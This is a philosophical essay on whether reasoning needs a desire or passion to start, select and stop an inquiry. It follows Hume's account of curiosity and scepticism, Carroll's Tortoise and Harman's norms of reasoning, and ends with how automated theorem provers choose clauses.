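# Whether Reason Needs Motivation to Start and Stop Thinking: Hume's Claim and Artificial Agents

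## What it means to ask whether thinking needs motivation

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his view, people use reason to discover facts and draw conclusions from them, but their motivation to act comes from what he called the passions. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a claim about action, especially moral action, but thinking is also something people do. They take up a question, look into some things and not others, and eventually settle the question or drop it. Does this activity also need a desire or an emotion behind it, or is reason enough? The question matters in practice too, because anyone who builds a reasoning machine has to decide what makes it start thinking and when it stops.

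Suppose a woman remembers everything she has read in a good public library, which is all of it. She is sitting comfortably and nobody is asking her anything. She isn't hungry, worried, bored or curious, and there is nothing she wants to change. She knows that the trains to the coast don't run on Sundays, that today is Sunday, and that the only bus leaves at six. It follows that nobody can leave for the coast by public transport after six today. Does she draw that conclusion? If she does, why that one and not one about the boiling point of mercury? And if something did start her thinking, what would make her stop, given that she knows enough to go on for years?

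For the case to work, the woman must have no desires at all, not even inactive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes occurrent desires, which are currently active in the mind, from standing desires, which are inactive until something triggers them. Its example is Nora, who notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter because she has a standing desire to know what tea is available. Perhaps no human being lacks both kinds. The imaginary limiting case is a purely inferential system, which draws inferences but has no motivational states. Whether logic alone would give such a system anything to do needs a separate argument.

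John Dewey, the American pragmatist, would have expected the woman not to think, in his demanding sense of the word. In *How We Think*, Dewey (1910) distinguished the flow of ideas that fills idle moments from reflective thought, in which each idea supports the next and the thinker examines the grounds for a belief. He held that reflective thought starts from a perplexity, such as that of a traveller who comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road and doesn't know which way to go. In "Experience and Thinking", a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that a person "wholly indifferent to the outcome" of events does not think about them at all. On his view, memories and images could still drift through the woman's head, but she would not engage in inquiry, an extended activity aimed at settling a question, with a beginning, a choice of what to consider and an end. An inference is a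 much smaller step, from some contents to another that they support. People who hear thunder conclude that a storm is near without setting out to do so. One can therefore accept that single inferences sometimes just happen and still doubt that inquiries do.

### Reason and passion in Hume

Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He argued, in brief, that if people care about neither of two things, learning that one causes the other makes no difference to them.

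Hume used "reason" for two operations. Demonstration compares ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning infers from experience how things in the world are related. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he defined reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that "reason alone" might mean only the activity of reasoning, or might also include the beliefs it produces. On the first reading, the woman's reason consists only of her logical powers, while on the second it also includes the library in her head. Including beliefs makes Hume's claim harder to defend, since beliefs about coming pleasure and pain plainly do move people, as Hume himself seems to accept elsewhere in the *Treatise*. But it also fits his definition better, because a person who discovers a truth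 ends up believing it. From here on, "reason" means the capacity to find out what is true and what follows from what, together with the resulting beliefs. *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* (Millican 2009) describes a long dispute over whether Hume's reason is mainly a power of inferring or something closer to perceiving, but the woman in the chair has plenty of either.

This is a narrow sense of "reason", even with beliefs included. The moral rationalists whom Hume opposed thought reason could also prescribe what people should do.

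Hume uses the word "passion" more broadly than people do today. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists the direct passions, which arise immediately from pleasure or pain, as including "desire and aversion, grief and joy, hope and fear". He considers many passions calm, among them benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. People know these calm passions more by their effects than by any feeling, and easily mistake them for reason. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quotes an example from one of Hume's later works: we say that a man is diligent in his profession from reason, when in fact a calm desire to be rich drives him.

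### What starts, selects and stops an inquiry

*Zetetic Epistemology* (Friedman, 2020) follows an example of inquiry from start to finish ("zetetic" means to do with inquiry). On a walk along the waterfront, Friedman wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", but doesn't pursue the question. The next week she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it. She searches online, finds that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, and decides against using them because her boat is a canoe. Friedman marks three moments in the inquiry: opening the question, beginning to work on it, and settling it.

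Hume's claim about action raises three questions when applied to a story like this. The first is what starts an inquiry. Friedman had her question for days before she did anything about it, and she notes that people have many more open questions than they can pursue, so only a few get through what she calls a bottleneck.

A thinker's goal can affect which contents enter its thinking. Dewey's traveller looks for signposts if he wants to reach a particular city, but other things count as evidence if he wants the most beautiful path. Salience, the degree to which something stands out for attention, can also affect the selection. The underlying difficulty is the relevance problem, which philosophers often call the frame problem. It is the problem of how to use what bears on the matter at hand without first examining everything that doesn't.

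And what ends an inquiry? An answer often does, but Friedman points out that boredom, interruption and death do it too.

Different things may start, steer and stop thinking. A manager's order may start a clerk's search through the files, the clerk's knowledge of the filing system may steer it, and a lunch break may end it. So showing that curiosity gets people thinking doesn't show that it also determines when they stop.

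Each question also has a causal form, about what makes the thinking happen, and a normative form, about what gives anyone a reason for it.

| | Causal form | Normative form |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Why did Friedman look up the prefix that week? | Should she have looked it up sooner, or at all? |
| Selecting | Why did she search online and not ask at the harbour? | Which source was the best one to consult? |
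| Stopping | Why did the search end at "steam screw"? | Was the evidence good enough to stop there? |

A growing literature addresses the normative question. Rosa (2024), in *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, asks when a person should start inquiring and which questions a person should leave alone. Haziza, in *Norms of Inquiry*, discusses Ann, who has just left her apartment, knows that she locked the door, and wants to check it anyway. It is easy to guess what causes her to want this, but even a complete account of her psychology would not settle whether she has a good reason to check. Philosophers disagree about that. Friedman has argued that people shouldn't inquire into a question while knowing the answer, and others reply that Ann may reasonably want to be surer than she is.

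Hume's line contains both forms, an "is" and an "ought". Mattey finds the "ought" puzzling and suggests that Hume may only have meant that we ought to *regard* reason as a slave, since all it does is infer. The puzzle matters for the normative questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about whether Hume thought reason requires people even to take the known means to their ends. If it doesn't, reason could never require anyone to begin or end an inquiry, however much depended on the answer, though passions might still cause people to do either.

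### The anxious cook and the kitchen timer

So far, "passion" has referred to states ranging from fear to a calm wish to be rich, but the claim about thinking needs more precise terms.

An emotion, here, is a felt state such as fear or curiosity that presents its object as good or bad in some way. This definition includes only two of an emotion's possible components, feeling and evaluation. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, describes a person who opens the fridge and finds spoiled food. She feels nauseous, her heart slows, she wrinkles her nose, she thinks about getting rid of the food, she strongly wants not to touch it, and she appraises it as bad. Theorists disagree about which of these components are necessary for disgust.

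A desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, whether or not the holder feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports an objection: if any tendency to produce a result were a desire, a woman who stutters would desire to stutter. The usual reply is that a desire disposes its holder to do whatever she believes is likely to bring the result about. Someone who desires a mango, for example, goes to the fridge, or to the shop if she thinks the fridge is empty.

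A motivational state is any state that ranks outcomes and moves a system toward those ranked higher. Desires are motivational states, and so are many emotions, though perhaps not all. The possible exceptions Tappolet mentions are regret, which concerns a past nobody can change, and compassion for Anna Karenina, who is fictional.

A control rule is a fixed instruction that starts, orders or halts a process without ranking any outcome as better.

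A cook baking a custard can illustrate the difference between an emotion, a motivational state and a control rule. Suppose she sets a timer for forty minutes and feels anxious, an emotion. Her stomach is tight, she pictures the custard curdled, and she keeps going back to look through the glass. Now suppose she has made this custard hundreds of times and feels nothing much about it. She still wants it to come out well, and this shows in what she would do if things went differently: she would take the custard out early if the oven ran hot, and watch the clock if the timer broke. She has a motivational state without a felt emotion. The timer's setting is a control rule. The cook chose forty minutes because she wanted a good custard, but the timer itself has no emotion or motivational state, and it rings at forty minutes whether the custard is perfect, burnt or still on the counter.

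"Passion" can therefore be understood in three ways. Felt emotion is the most demanding, motivational states, felt or not, are less so, and control rules require almost nothing. The boundary between the last two is not sharp. The oven's thermostat turns the heat on when the oven is too cool and off when it is too hot, so the oven approaches the same temperature from either side. The definitions don't quite settle whether the thermostat thereby ranks that temperature above others.

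### How the choice of grade changes the claim

If the timer's setting counts as a passion, the claim that thinking needs passion is trivially true. Any process that stops has something that stops it, and "passion" would just name that thing. In long division as taught in school, the rule to stop when there are no more digits to bring down would count as a passion.

If only felt emotion counts as motivation, the claim that thinking needs motivation is bold. It implies that no bookkeeper ever checks a column of figures while feeling nothing about it, or that a bookkeeper who seems to do so is motivated by an unnoticed feeling. One clear case of someone starting, carrying through and finishing an inquiry without feeling would refute the claim.

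A system would refute the claim about motivational states if it followed control rules to take up questions, choose what to consider and stop, without ranking any outcomes. The unfeeling bookkeeper does not refute this claim, because she may still want the books to balance.

It is easy to slip into the trivial version of the claim without noticing. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a page in an online index of philosophical work, philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. In that sense of the word, there is little to dispute in the claim that motivation requires desire. Hume's calm passions raise a similar problem. If people know these passions mainly by their effects, a defender of Hume can answer any example of a dispassionate thinker by saying that a calm passion must have been at work. This reply is informative only if the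 supposed passion predicts something further, as the calm cook's wanting predicts what she would do with a hot oven.

Definitions of inquiry and desire can settle in advance whether thinking needs motivation. Haziza takes inquiry to require an attitude such as curiosity, wondering or an intention to find out, so a person who opens the fridge only to exercise an arm isn't inquiring into what's in it. That is sensible for Haziza's purposes, but if "inquiry" means something that involves curiosity or a similar attitude, then inquiry requires motivation by definition, and no argument from Hume is needed to show it. An activity can be aimed at settling a question because of how someone designed it or who ordered it, so it is better to leave open whether the inquirer must want anything. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes one kind of desire as a state in which a person's attention keeps going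 to considerations in favour of something. If "desire" means this, then desire selects what people consider by definition. The more common account defines desire by what it disposes people to do, which leaves open whether desire also selects what they consider.

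## Hume on what makes us act and what makes us inquire

Hume had two aims in the section of the *Treatise* where he calls reason the slave of the passions. He wanted to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in deciding what a person does. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. All reasoning is either demonstration or probable reasoning about causes and effects.
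2. Demonstration deals only with ideas, while the will deals with real things. So demonstration affects what people do only by helping them judge causes and effects.
3. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move people who are indifferent to both.
4. So reason alone never gives anyone an impulse to act.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back the impulse of a passion.
6. So reason alone can never hold back a passion.

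Hume's example of demonstration is a merchant who wants to know the total of his accounts with someone. Adding up the figures is pure arithmetic, but the merchant does it to learn what single sum would have the effect of paying his debt.

Most of the argument depends on the step about indifference, which later rationalists reject. Hume supports it by describing people who are not indifferent. If they expect pain or pleasure from something, they feel aversion or attraction towards it. The emotion then extends to its causes and effects, "making us cast our view on every side", and we reason to find out what these are. Suppose a farmer whose hay is lying cut sees dark clouds. He dreads losing the hay, so he looks at the sky, the cart and the barn, and works out whether he can load before the rain. If he concludes that the storm will pass to the north, he leaves the hay. His reasoning changes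 what he does, but if he didn't care about the hay, no conclusion about the storm would get him to load the cart.

In the last two steps, Hume treats passions as something like forces. To hold back a passion, reason would have to push against it, and anything that could do that could also produce an action by itself. He has already argued that reason alone cannot produce an action.

Hume accepts that reason can end a desire indirectly, by removing a belief that the desire depends on. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it once you convince him that it isn't. The longing itself could not have been false, because a passion no more represents something than a man's height does. Only the judgments that go with a passion can be mistaken, either about whether its object exists or about how to get it. This is the basis of Hume's notorious remark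 that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. By the same argument, it wouldn't be contrary to reason to have no interest in a question, however much depended on the answer. An engineer who knew that lives depended on a bridge, and still didn't care whether it was safe, would be making no mistake that reason, as Hume understands it, could correct.

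### From moving the body to moving the mind

The merchant and the farmer are thinking as well as acting. In Hume's description, the emotion comes first and the reasoning follows, so his account of action already explains how some reasoning begins. The emotion also directs the reasoning. The merchant adds up only his accounts with this one person, and he can stop at the total because the total is what he needs.

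This covers only reasoning that serves some practical end. Hume's definition of the will, in the section on liberty and necessity, allows a more general conclusion. He defines the will as the impression people feel when they "knowingly give rise to" a new motion of the body or a "new perception of our mind". He uses "perception" for anything in the mind, including ideas. So a woman who deliberately pictures the street she grew up in exercises her will as much as one who raises her arm. If reason alone can't give rise to an act of will, it can't make her call up that picture, and it can't make anyone deliberately begin or continue an inquiry.

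Hume does not state this conclusion explicitly, but it follows from what he says. In *The Title Principle (or Lack Thereof) in the Enquiry*, Qu accepts a version of it in passing, saying that on Hume's theory of motivation any pursuit, including philosophy, must involve some passion.

The word "knowingly" limits the conclusion, since many thoughts come without anyone choosing to have them, and philosophers still dispute how much of thinking is action. Hume says in the *Appendix* to the *Treatise* that the mind can separate, unite, mix and vary its ideas as it pleases, but that belief "depends not on the will". You can decide to imagine that the bridge is safe, or to go and inspect it, but you can't decide to believe that it's safe.

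### Why people want to know things

The merchant needs his total to pay a debt, but plenty of inquiry has no such use. In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, the last section of the book on the passions, Hume tries to explain why people pursue this kind of inquiry.

Hume thinks the chief pleasure of inquiry is using one's mind, so people don't inquire simply because they want truth. You can find that two bodies are equal by measuring them with a pair of compasses or by a mathematical proof. Both conclusions are true and people are about equally sure of both, but only the proof gives much pleasure. Simple sums are as certain as the deepest algebra, yet they are dull or even painful to do. People like to follow a mathematician's demonstrations, but would get little entertainment from someone who only told them the results, however much they trusted him.

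Hume argues that a truth must also seem important, because the pleasure of using one's mind doesn't explain why people work on some hard problems and ignore others. Anyone can invent algebra problems endlessly, for example, but few mathematicians enjoy doing so. He is puzzled that some scholars have ruined their health and neglected their fortunes in search of truths they thought useful to the world, although their conduct showed no concern for the rest of mankind. They would lose interest if they learned that their discoveries were useless, even though they don't care about the uses.

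His solution is that people can take a faint interest in things they don't really care about. A man looking over a city's fortifications enjoys seeing how well the walls and ditches protect the inhabitants, even if he is their enemy. Hume calls this a remote kind of sympathy, and raises the objection that it is far too weak to sustain years of study. He replies that the importance of a truth adds little pleasure of its own and mainly serves to "fix our attention". Once people are paying attention, they get pleasure from exercising their minds.

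Hume adds that people who pursue something for the sake of the activity come to care about getting it, and feel uneasy if they fail. He compares this to hunting. A rich man who has no interest in money enjoys shooting partridges and pheasants but gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, because people don't eat them. He is pleased to bring home half a dozen woodcocks after several hours in the fields, though he ignores chances to make ten times as much elsewhere. Similarly, many gamblers give up a sure gain in order to play, but they get no satisfaction from playing for nothing. The stakes and the game give pleasure only together, and Hume compares them to two clear liquids that turn coloured when mixed.

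In this theory, different parts of one passion, curiosity, explain why people start thinking, which problems they choose and when they stop. They take up a problem because it seems important, keep at it because they enjoy thinking, and stop when they have the answer they have come to care about. Without that concern for the answer, a curious person would have no more reason to reach it than someone out for a stroll has to reach a particular tree.

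Hume adds a second kind of curiosity, which comes from the discomfort of doubt. Some people have an insatiable desire to know their neighbours' business, even though it doesn't affect them. They have to rely on what others tell them, so they get no mental exercise from it either. According to Hume, a person in doubt keeps switching from one idea to another, and these sudden changes are unpleasant until a settled belief ends them. Some doubts aren't uncomfortable enough to make a person curious. A stranger arriving in a town may be quite indifferent to the inhabitants' histories, but after living among them for some time he is as curious as they are.

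If a gossip keeps asking questions because doubt is uncomfortable, any belief that settles the doubt will stop her, whether it is true or false. This kind of curiosity can therefore explain why an inquiry ended, but it gives no assurance that the conclusion is true.

Watts (2021), in *Reading Hume on the Passions*, points out that Hume's theory was unusual. The standard view, from Aristotle to Hobbes and beyond, was that people have an innate desire to know. Watts reads Hume as replacing this desire with a passion for entertainment, which any entertaining object can satisfy and which becomes a love of truth only in the course of the pursuit. On this reading, Hume wanted to explain even science by principles that also operate in animals. He had noted earlier that dogs hunt more eagerly in a pack, and attributed this to sympathy. Watts admits that this account of Hume's larger design is rather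 speculative, but the hunting comparison is central to the text.

Gossips seem to be a counterexample to Hume's own argument about action. He says that it can never "in the least concern us" to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both, but gossips want to know the causes of quarrels that don't affect their interests. The two passages are consistent only if being curious about something means not being indifferent to it. That reading could make the premise trivial, since anyone who looks into something would then count as not indifferent to it. The premise avoids this because Hume makes many claims about curiosity that could be false. For example, it would count against his theory if people enjoyed being handed theorems as much as proving them, or if newcomers to a town were as nosy as old residents.

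### Why Hume gave up philosophy for backgammon

Hume also thought about what ends an inquiry, because he believed he had found one that reason could never finish. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, he starts from the fact that people make mistakes even in sums. Merchants, for example, rely on the structure of their accounts to catch errors. So whenever someone reaches a conclusion, he should judge how reliable he is at this sort of reasoning and lower his confidence a little. But that second judgment may also be mistaken, so he should check it too, and so on without end. Hume concludes that after enough checks no confidence would remain.

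That last step is mathematically wrong. If the first check lowers a person's confidence by ten percentage points, the next by five, the next by two and a half, and so on, the total loss never reaches twenty points, however many checks he makes. But the problem of when to stop remains whether confidence falls to zero or levels off at eighty per cent, because nothing in the rules of reasoning, as Hume describes them, determines which check should be the last.

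In practice, people stop checking their reasoning almost at once. Hume says that after the first or second check the activity becomes "forc'd and unnatural", the ideas grow faint, and further doubts have less effect. People's beliefs survive because they find it hard to imagine anything so remote from ordinary life. No argument ends the checking and, at least on the face of his account, no desire does either. This limit stops the process without ranking any outcome as better.

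In *Conclusion of this book*, the chapter that closes Book 1 of the *Treatise*, Hume describes what happened when he kept thinking about such doubts. He concluded that the understanding, "when it acts alone", destroys every belief, but that a policy of ignoring all elaborate reasoning would also get rid of science and philosophy, and would itself rest on an elaborate piece of reasoning. He could see no way out, and fell into a despair in which he no longer knew where he was or what he was. Reasoning couldn't relieve his despair, but having dinner, playing backgammon and talking with his friends did. After three or four hours, his speculations looked so "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he couldn't bring himself to go back to them. He felt ready to throw his books in the fire, and asked what obligation he had to spend time on something that served neither mankind nor his own interest.

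Later, tired of company and alone in his room or walking by a river, Hume became curious again. He wanted to know the principles of morals and government, and it bothered him that he called some things beautiful and others ugly without knowing why. He also hoped to make a name for himself. He felt that he would lose pleasure if he turned to other business, and he calls this "the origin of my philosophy." Readers in the same mood may follow him, he says, and the rest should follow their own inclinations and wait for their good humour to return.

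This is one man's polished account of himself, so it can't prove much about other people. Hume had found no flaw in the sceptical arguments by the time he finished dinner, but his state of mind had changed, and with it his willingness to go on. Passion doesn't explain all of that change, since he also credits his recovery to relaxation and to the lively impressions of his senses. His return to philosophy is better evidence of passion's role, because he names the passions that brought him back. He adds that he would have ended up asking such questions even without curiosity and ambition, because people can hardly confine their thoughts to everyday things, though he partly retracts this by remarking that many honest gentlemen in England do so.

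### The Title Principle

Between his descriptions of playing backgammon and walking by a river, Hume wrote two sentences that scholars have argued over ever since. He says we ought to assent to reason where it "is lively, and mixes itself with some propensity", and that where it doesn't, it "never can have any title to operate upon us." Don Garrett, a leading Hume scholar, named this the Title Principle in 1997.

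According to Qu, several commentators, including Garrett, consider the principle central to Hume's answer to scepticism. On this reading, endless checking of one's own faculties has no claim on us because it is laborious and engages no inclination, whereas philosophy pursued out of curiosity and ambition does. Henry Allison also gives the principle an important place in the chapter, but he questions whether Hume has any right to it. Allison says that Hume can't continue his inquiry without the principle, but that this need doesn't entitle him to it, just as a man whose life plans require the crown jewels isn't entitled to take them. Garrett has suggested that the principle needs no independent support, because we can confirm it afterwards by seeing that it recommends beliefs we already thought justified. Qu considers this second best. Other critics object that superstition is also lively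 and stirs strong passions, so the principle can't favour philosophy over it.

Qu argues that Hume later dropped the principle. In the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume recommends a cautious scepticism partly because it mingles with no "natural affection or propensity". He warns that the passions push people further towards the side they already favour. He makes an exception for the love of truth, which this philosophy leaves intact, so one might try to save a weaker principle on which only curiosity gives reasoning its title. Qu replies that people can be curious about superstition as well, and that Hume never offers curiosity as a reason for accepting his scepticism. The textual case is strong, because a writer who still held the Title Principle would hardly recommend a philosophy for being unconnected with the passions.

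The dispute is about whether a passion can justify *assent*. It doesn't affect Hume's causal claim, since Qu agrees that nobody pursues philosophy without some passion. The merchant example shows that these are separate matters, because he may need a desire to make him open the account book but still shouldn't let his hopes affect the total. Whether he should open it at all is another question. Hume asks a similar one about his own studies, and weighs pleasure, private interest, service to mankind, safety and his poor prospects of reaching the truth. His argument about indifference implies that none of these would move a person who didn't care about it.

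### Thinking that needs no wish

On Hume's own account, much thinking needs no passion to start it. In *Of the causes of belief*, he describes a traveller who stops when he comes to a river. The traveller knows he would sink and drown if he walked on, but he doesn't recall past drownings and reason from them. Experience has joined water with sinking and sinking with suffocation so firmly in his mind that he passes from one idea to the next before he has time to reflect. Hume calls this custom, and thinks that all beliefs about causes and effects ultimately depend on it. The traveller's expectation that he would drown doesn't depend on any desire, though he may need a wish to live in order to stop walking.

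Custom can also produce whole trains of thought. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, Hume describes sitting by his fire when he hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, and a porter brings him a letter from a friend two hundred leagues away. He concludes that the door still exists although he can't see it, that the stairs must still be there because the porter couldn't have reached his room without them, and that a sea and a continent lie between him and his friend. His mind was not idle beforehand, since he had been reflecting that neither his senses nor his memory could confirm that things he wasn't perceiving still existed, but he thinks something similar happens at almost every moment of his life. He adds that once the imagination has started on a train of thinking, it tends to carry on "without any new impulse", like a galley that the oars have set in motion. He goes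 further in the chapter on scepticism about reason, where he says that nature has made people judge as inevitably as they breathe, and that they can't stop themselves thinking while they are awake.

Watts reports that Norman Kemp Smith, an influential twentieth-century interpreter, took belief to be a passion for Hume, so that the maxim that reason is the slave of the passions applies to knowledge as well as to ethics. Hume does call belief a feeling. But in the *Appendix* he says that this feeling is a firmer way of conceiving an idea. He denies that it is a separate impression added to the idea, in the way that desire is added to the thought of something good. The traveller's belief that he would drown doesn't rank drowning below staying dry, so it isn't a motivational state, even if we call it a passion.

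Hume often criticises people for their beliefs, but it is hard to see how he can if beliefs are involuntary. In *Hume's Doxastic Involuntarism* (2017), Qu examines the suggestion that people are answerable for what they voluntarily did before forming a belief. A juror who slept through the evidence can't help what she now believes, but she could have stayed awake. Qu argues that this can't explain how a belief can be rational or irrational at the moment someone holds it. That seems right, since two jurors may listen equally well, yet one may draw a good conclusion and the other a bad one.

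Even so, the suggestion puts the line between voluntary and involuntary thinking in about the right place. For Hume, passion makes people take up a question deliberately, keep their attention on it when it gets difficult, and return to it after dinner. Custom produces each step from evidence to belief, as well as much idle thought, although he allows that the steps are livelier when a person is attentive. Some inquiries end because the motive is satisfied, as when the merchant has what he wanted or the gossip's doubt is gone, but the sceptic stops checking because nobody can keep it up.

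The woman in the chair, who wants nothing, would therefore still have thoughts. If she heard a bus go by, she would believe that there was a bus outside, and might find herself picturing its passengers. Custom explains how people get from hearing the noise to believing there is a bus. But the conclusion that nobody can leave for the coast after six follows logically from facts she already knows, and custom doesn't explain what would bring those facts together in her mind.

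## Why logic alone does not say when to infer

What the woman in the chair knows about the Sunday trains and the six o'clock bus implies that nobody can leave for the coast after six. It is tempting to think that this is enough to make a rational person draw the conclusion, or at least to give her a reason to. The following argument denies it:

1. Logic determines what follows from what.
2. Endlessly many things follow from any premise.
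3. That something follows does not settle whether anyone should infer it now.
4. So a system that goes only by what follows has no reason to draw one conclusion rather than another, to begin, or to stop.

The second premise is easy to check. If the trains don't run on Sundays, then either the trains don't run on Sundays or whales are fish. You can put any statement after the "or", so there are infinitely many such conclusions. They are worthless, but they follow just as strictly as the conclusion about the bus. The third premise needs more support, and some of it comes from a humorous story about a tortoise.

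### The Tortoise who wouldn't conclude

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagines Achilles and a tortoise discussing an argument from Euclid. The Tortoise grants two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles tries to get him to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other.

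The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as a reader who accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. When Achilles asks him to accept C, he agrees, provided that Achilles writes it in his notebook. Achilles then says that the Tortoise must accept Z, but this relies on another hypothetical, (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles declares that logic will now force him to, and the Tortoise has him write this down as (E). Some months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to go.

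The extra premises don't help, because Z already followed from A and B. The Tortoise never moves from the premises to the conclusion, and nothing Achilles writes in the notebook can replace that step. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody published a response in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

Philosophers disagree about the lesson of Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. Engel (2004) explains in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* that Gilbert Ryle concluded that being able to infer is a practical skill, not knowledge of one more truth. Gilbert Harman came to a similar view. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) points out that the Tortoise could also accept the rule "From A and B infer Z" and still refuse to infer Z. If we reply that he hasn't really accepted the rule until he follows it, we are saying that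 he needs "a disposition or readiness" to draw the conclusion, as well as premises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, makes the same point about minds in general in *Created Already In Motion*. A mind needs a process that adds a conclusion to its beliefs when it accepts the premises. A rock has no such process, and no argument will give it one. A reader objected that the Tortoise would then demand a second process telling him to run the first. Yudkowsky answered that these processes "don't say things; they do things." This seems right, because the regress arises only if each step requires another statement to authorize it.

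Carroll's story less clearly supports Hume. Suppose the Tortoise badly wants to know whether the two sides are equal, has A and B in front of him, and still doesn't conclude Z. His desire might make him consider A and B for longer, but he would still need the ability to infer Z from them. He therefore lacks a disposition to infer, which need not be a desire.

In *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010), Pascal Engel sides with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. He argues that no norm of reasoning can by itself "make the mind move" and that only the brute force of belief can. Engel calls this conclusion Humean. If so, it is closer to Hume's account of custom than to his account of the passions. In Hume's example, custom carries a traveller from the sight of a river to the thought of drowning.

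### Why nobody should believe everything that follows

Carroll's dialogue shows that an implication doesn't make anyone infer. Harman argues that people often shouldn't infer what their beliefs imply, because reasoning differs from proof. He uses "reasoning" to mean a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can remove beliefs as well as add them. Logical principles such as modus ponens, by which *q* follows from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", hold without exception, but they aren't about belief.

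Suppose a man believes that his wife is at work, and that if she is at work, her car isn't in the drive. It follows that the car isn't in the drive. But he looks out the window and sees the car. He should give up one of his two beliefs, even though the implication is valid.

Harman's other exception is for conclusions that are true but pointless. He says that the mind is finite and that it would be irrational to fill it with as many consequences of one's beliefs as possible. People can implicitly believe endlessly many things, such as that 10,001 plus 1 is 10,002, without storing each one, but explicit beliefs take up time and memory. In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) made it a principle of reasoning that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivialities. He added that they should adopt a new belief only if they are interested in whether it is true.

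He did think implication was relevant. Another principle from the same work, included in a later reprint of *Change in View* (2012), is that an immediate implication of what you believe "can be a reason" to believe it. This is compatible with the third premise, which is only that an implication doesn't settle whether to believe it.

Harman argues against cluttering the mind with trivial conclusions because they waste time and leave no room for other things. That is a drawback only for someone with a better use for the time and room, and the woman in the chair has none. His condition of interest might seem to bring desire in at once, because a woman with no interests would never have grounds to add a belief, but his argument against clutter gives her no reason to avoid trivial inferences. She also has no reason to infer a triviality just because it follows from what she believes.

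The argument applies to thinkers that take some steps before others, as all known thinkers do. A mind with unlimited speed and memory would be an exception, because it could draw every conclusion at once and would never need to choose between them or conduct inquiries.

### A theorem prover working on the bus problem

Automated theorem provers are programs that search for logical proofs. They are almost purely inferential, and we can see exactly what their designers had to add to the logic.

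Many of the best provers work by contradiction. You give the prover some premises and a conclusion to prove, and it adds the opposite of that conclusion to the premises. If it can then derive a contradiction, the conclusion follows. The premises take the form of clauses, each of which is a single statement or several statements with "or" between them. For the woman's problem, four clauses will do:

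1. It is Sunday.
2. It isn't Sunday, or no train is running.
3. A train is running, or nobody can leave after six.
4. Someone can leave after six.

The last is the opposite of what the prover has to prove. Most provers of this kind run a procedure called the given-clause algorithm, as Suda (2025) explains in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*. All clauses start on a waiting list. In each round the prover picks one clause, moves it to an active list, combines it with those already there, and puts any new conclusions on the waiting list. Here it combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its denial. It crosses out the statement and its denial and keeps whatever is left.

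The prover also needs a way to pick the next clause. Suppose it always picks the one with the fewest statements, breaking ties by picking the oldest.

| Round | Clause it picks | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is Sunday. | None |
| 2 | Someone can leave after six. | None |
| 3 | It isn't Sunday, or no train is running. | No train is running. |
| 4 | No train is running. | None |
| 5 | A train is running, or nobody can leave after six. | A train is running. Nobody can leave after six. It isn't Sunday, or nobody can leave after six. |
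| 6 | A train is running. | Contradiction with "No train is running" |

In round five the prover derives what the user wanted to prove. A person would probably stop there, but the prover continues because its rule is to halt at a contradiction, and it hasn't yet compared "Nobody can leave after six" with "Someone can leave after six".

The search began because someone typed a command. Without one, the four clauses could sit in a file for years and the prover would derive nothing from them. The clauses also didn't determine which clause the prover took next. If it always took the oldest, it would need seven rounds.

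One extra round doesn't matter, but real provers can generate thousands or even millions of clauses within seconds. According to *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021), the waiting list grows roughly as the square of the active list, so the prover leaves most clauses waiting. If a prover always took the lightest clause, it might never reach a heavy one it needed, because lighter ones could keep arriving. Provers therefore usually alternate between light clauses and old ones. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) describes a prover that does this, and notes that regularly choosing old clauses ensures that every clause eventually gets processed.

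A perfect rule would pick only the clauses that end up in the proof. Suda observes that such a rule must be too hard to compute, because it would practically eliminate the search. The prover could follow it only if it already had the proof.

Changing only how a prover chooses clauses can about double the number of problems it solves, even though its logic stays the same. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained neural networks to choose clauses for Vampire, a leading prover. The networks learned from Vampire's earlier successes to give higher scores to clauses similar to those used in proofs. The rest of the prover's setup was unchanged, and it had about twelve seconds for each problem. On 5,000 test problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, Vampire solved 1,543 with its standard selection rule and 3,101 with a trained network. On 5,000 problems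 from another proof system, Coq, the number rose from 399 to 772.

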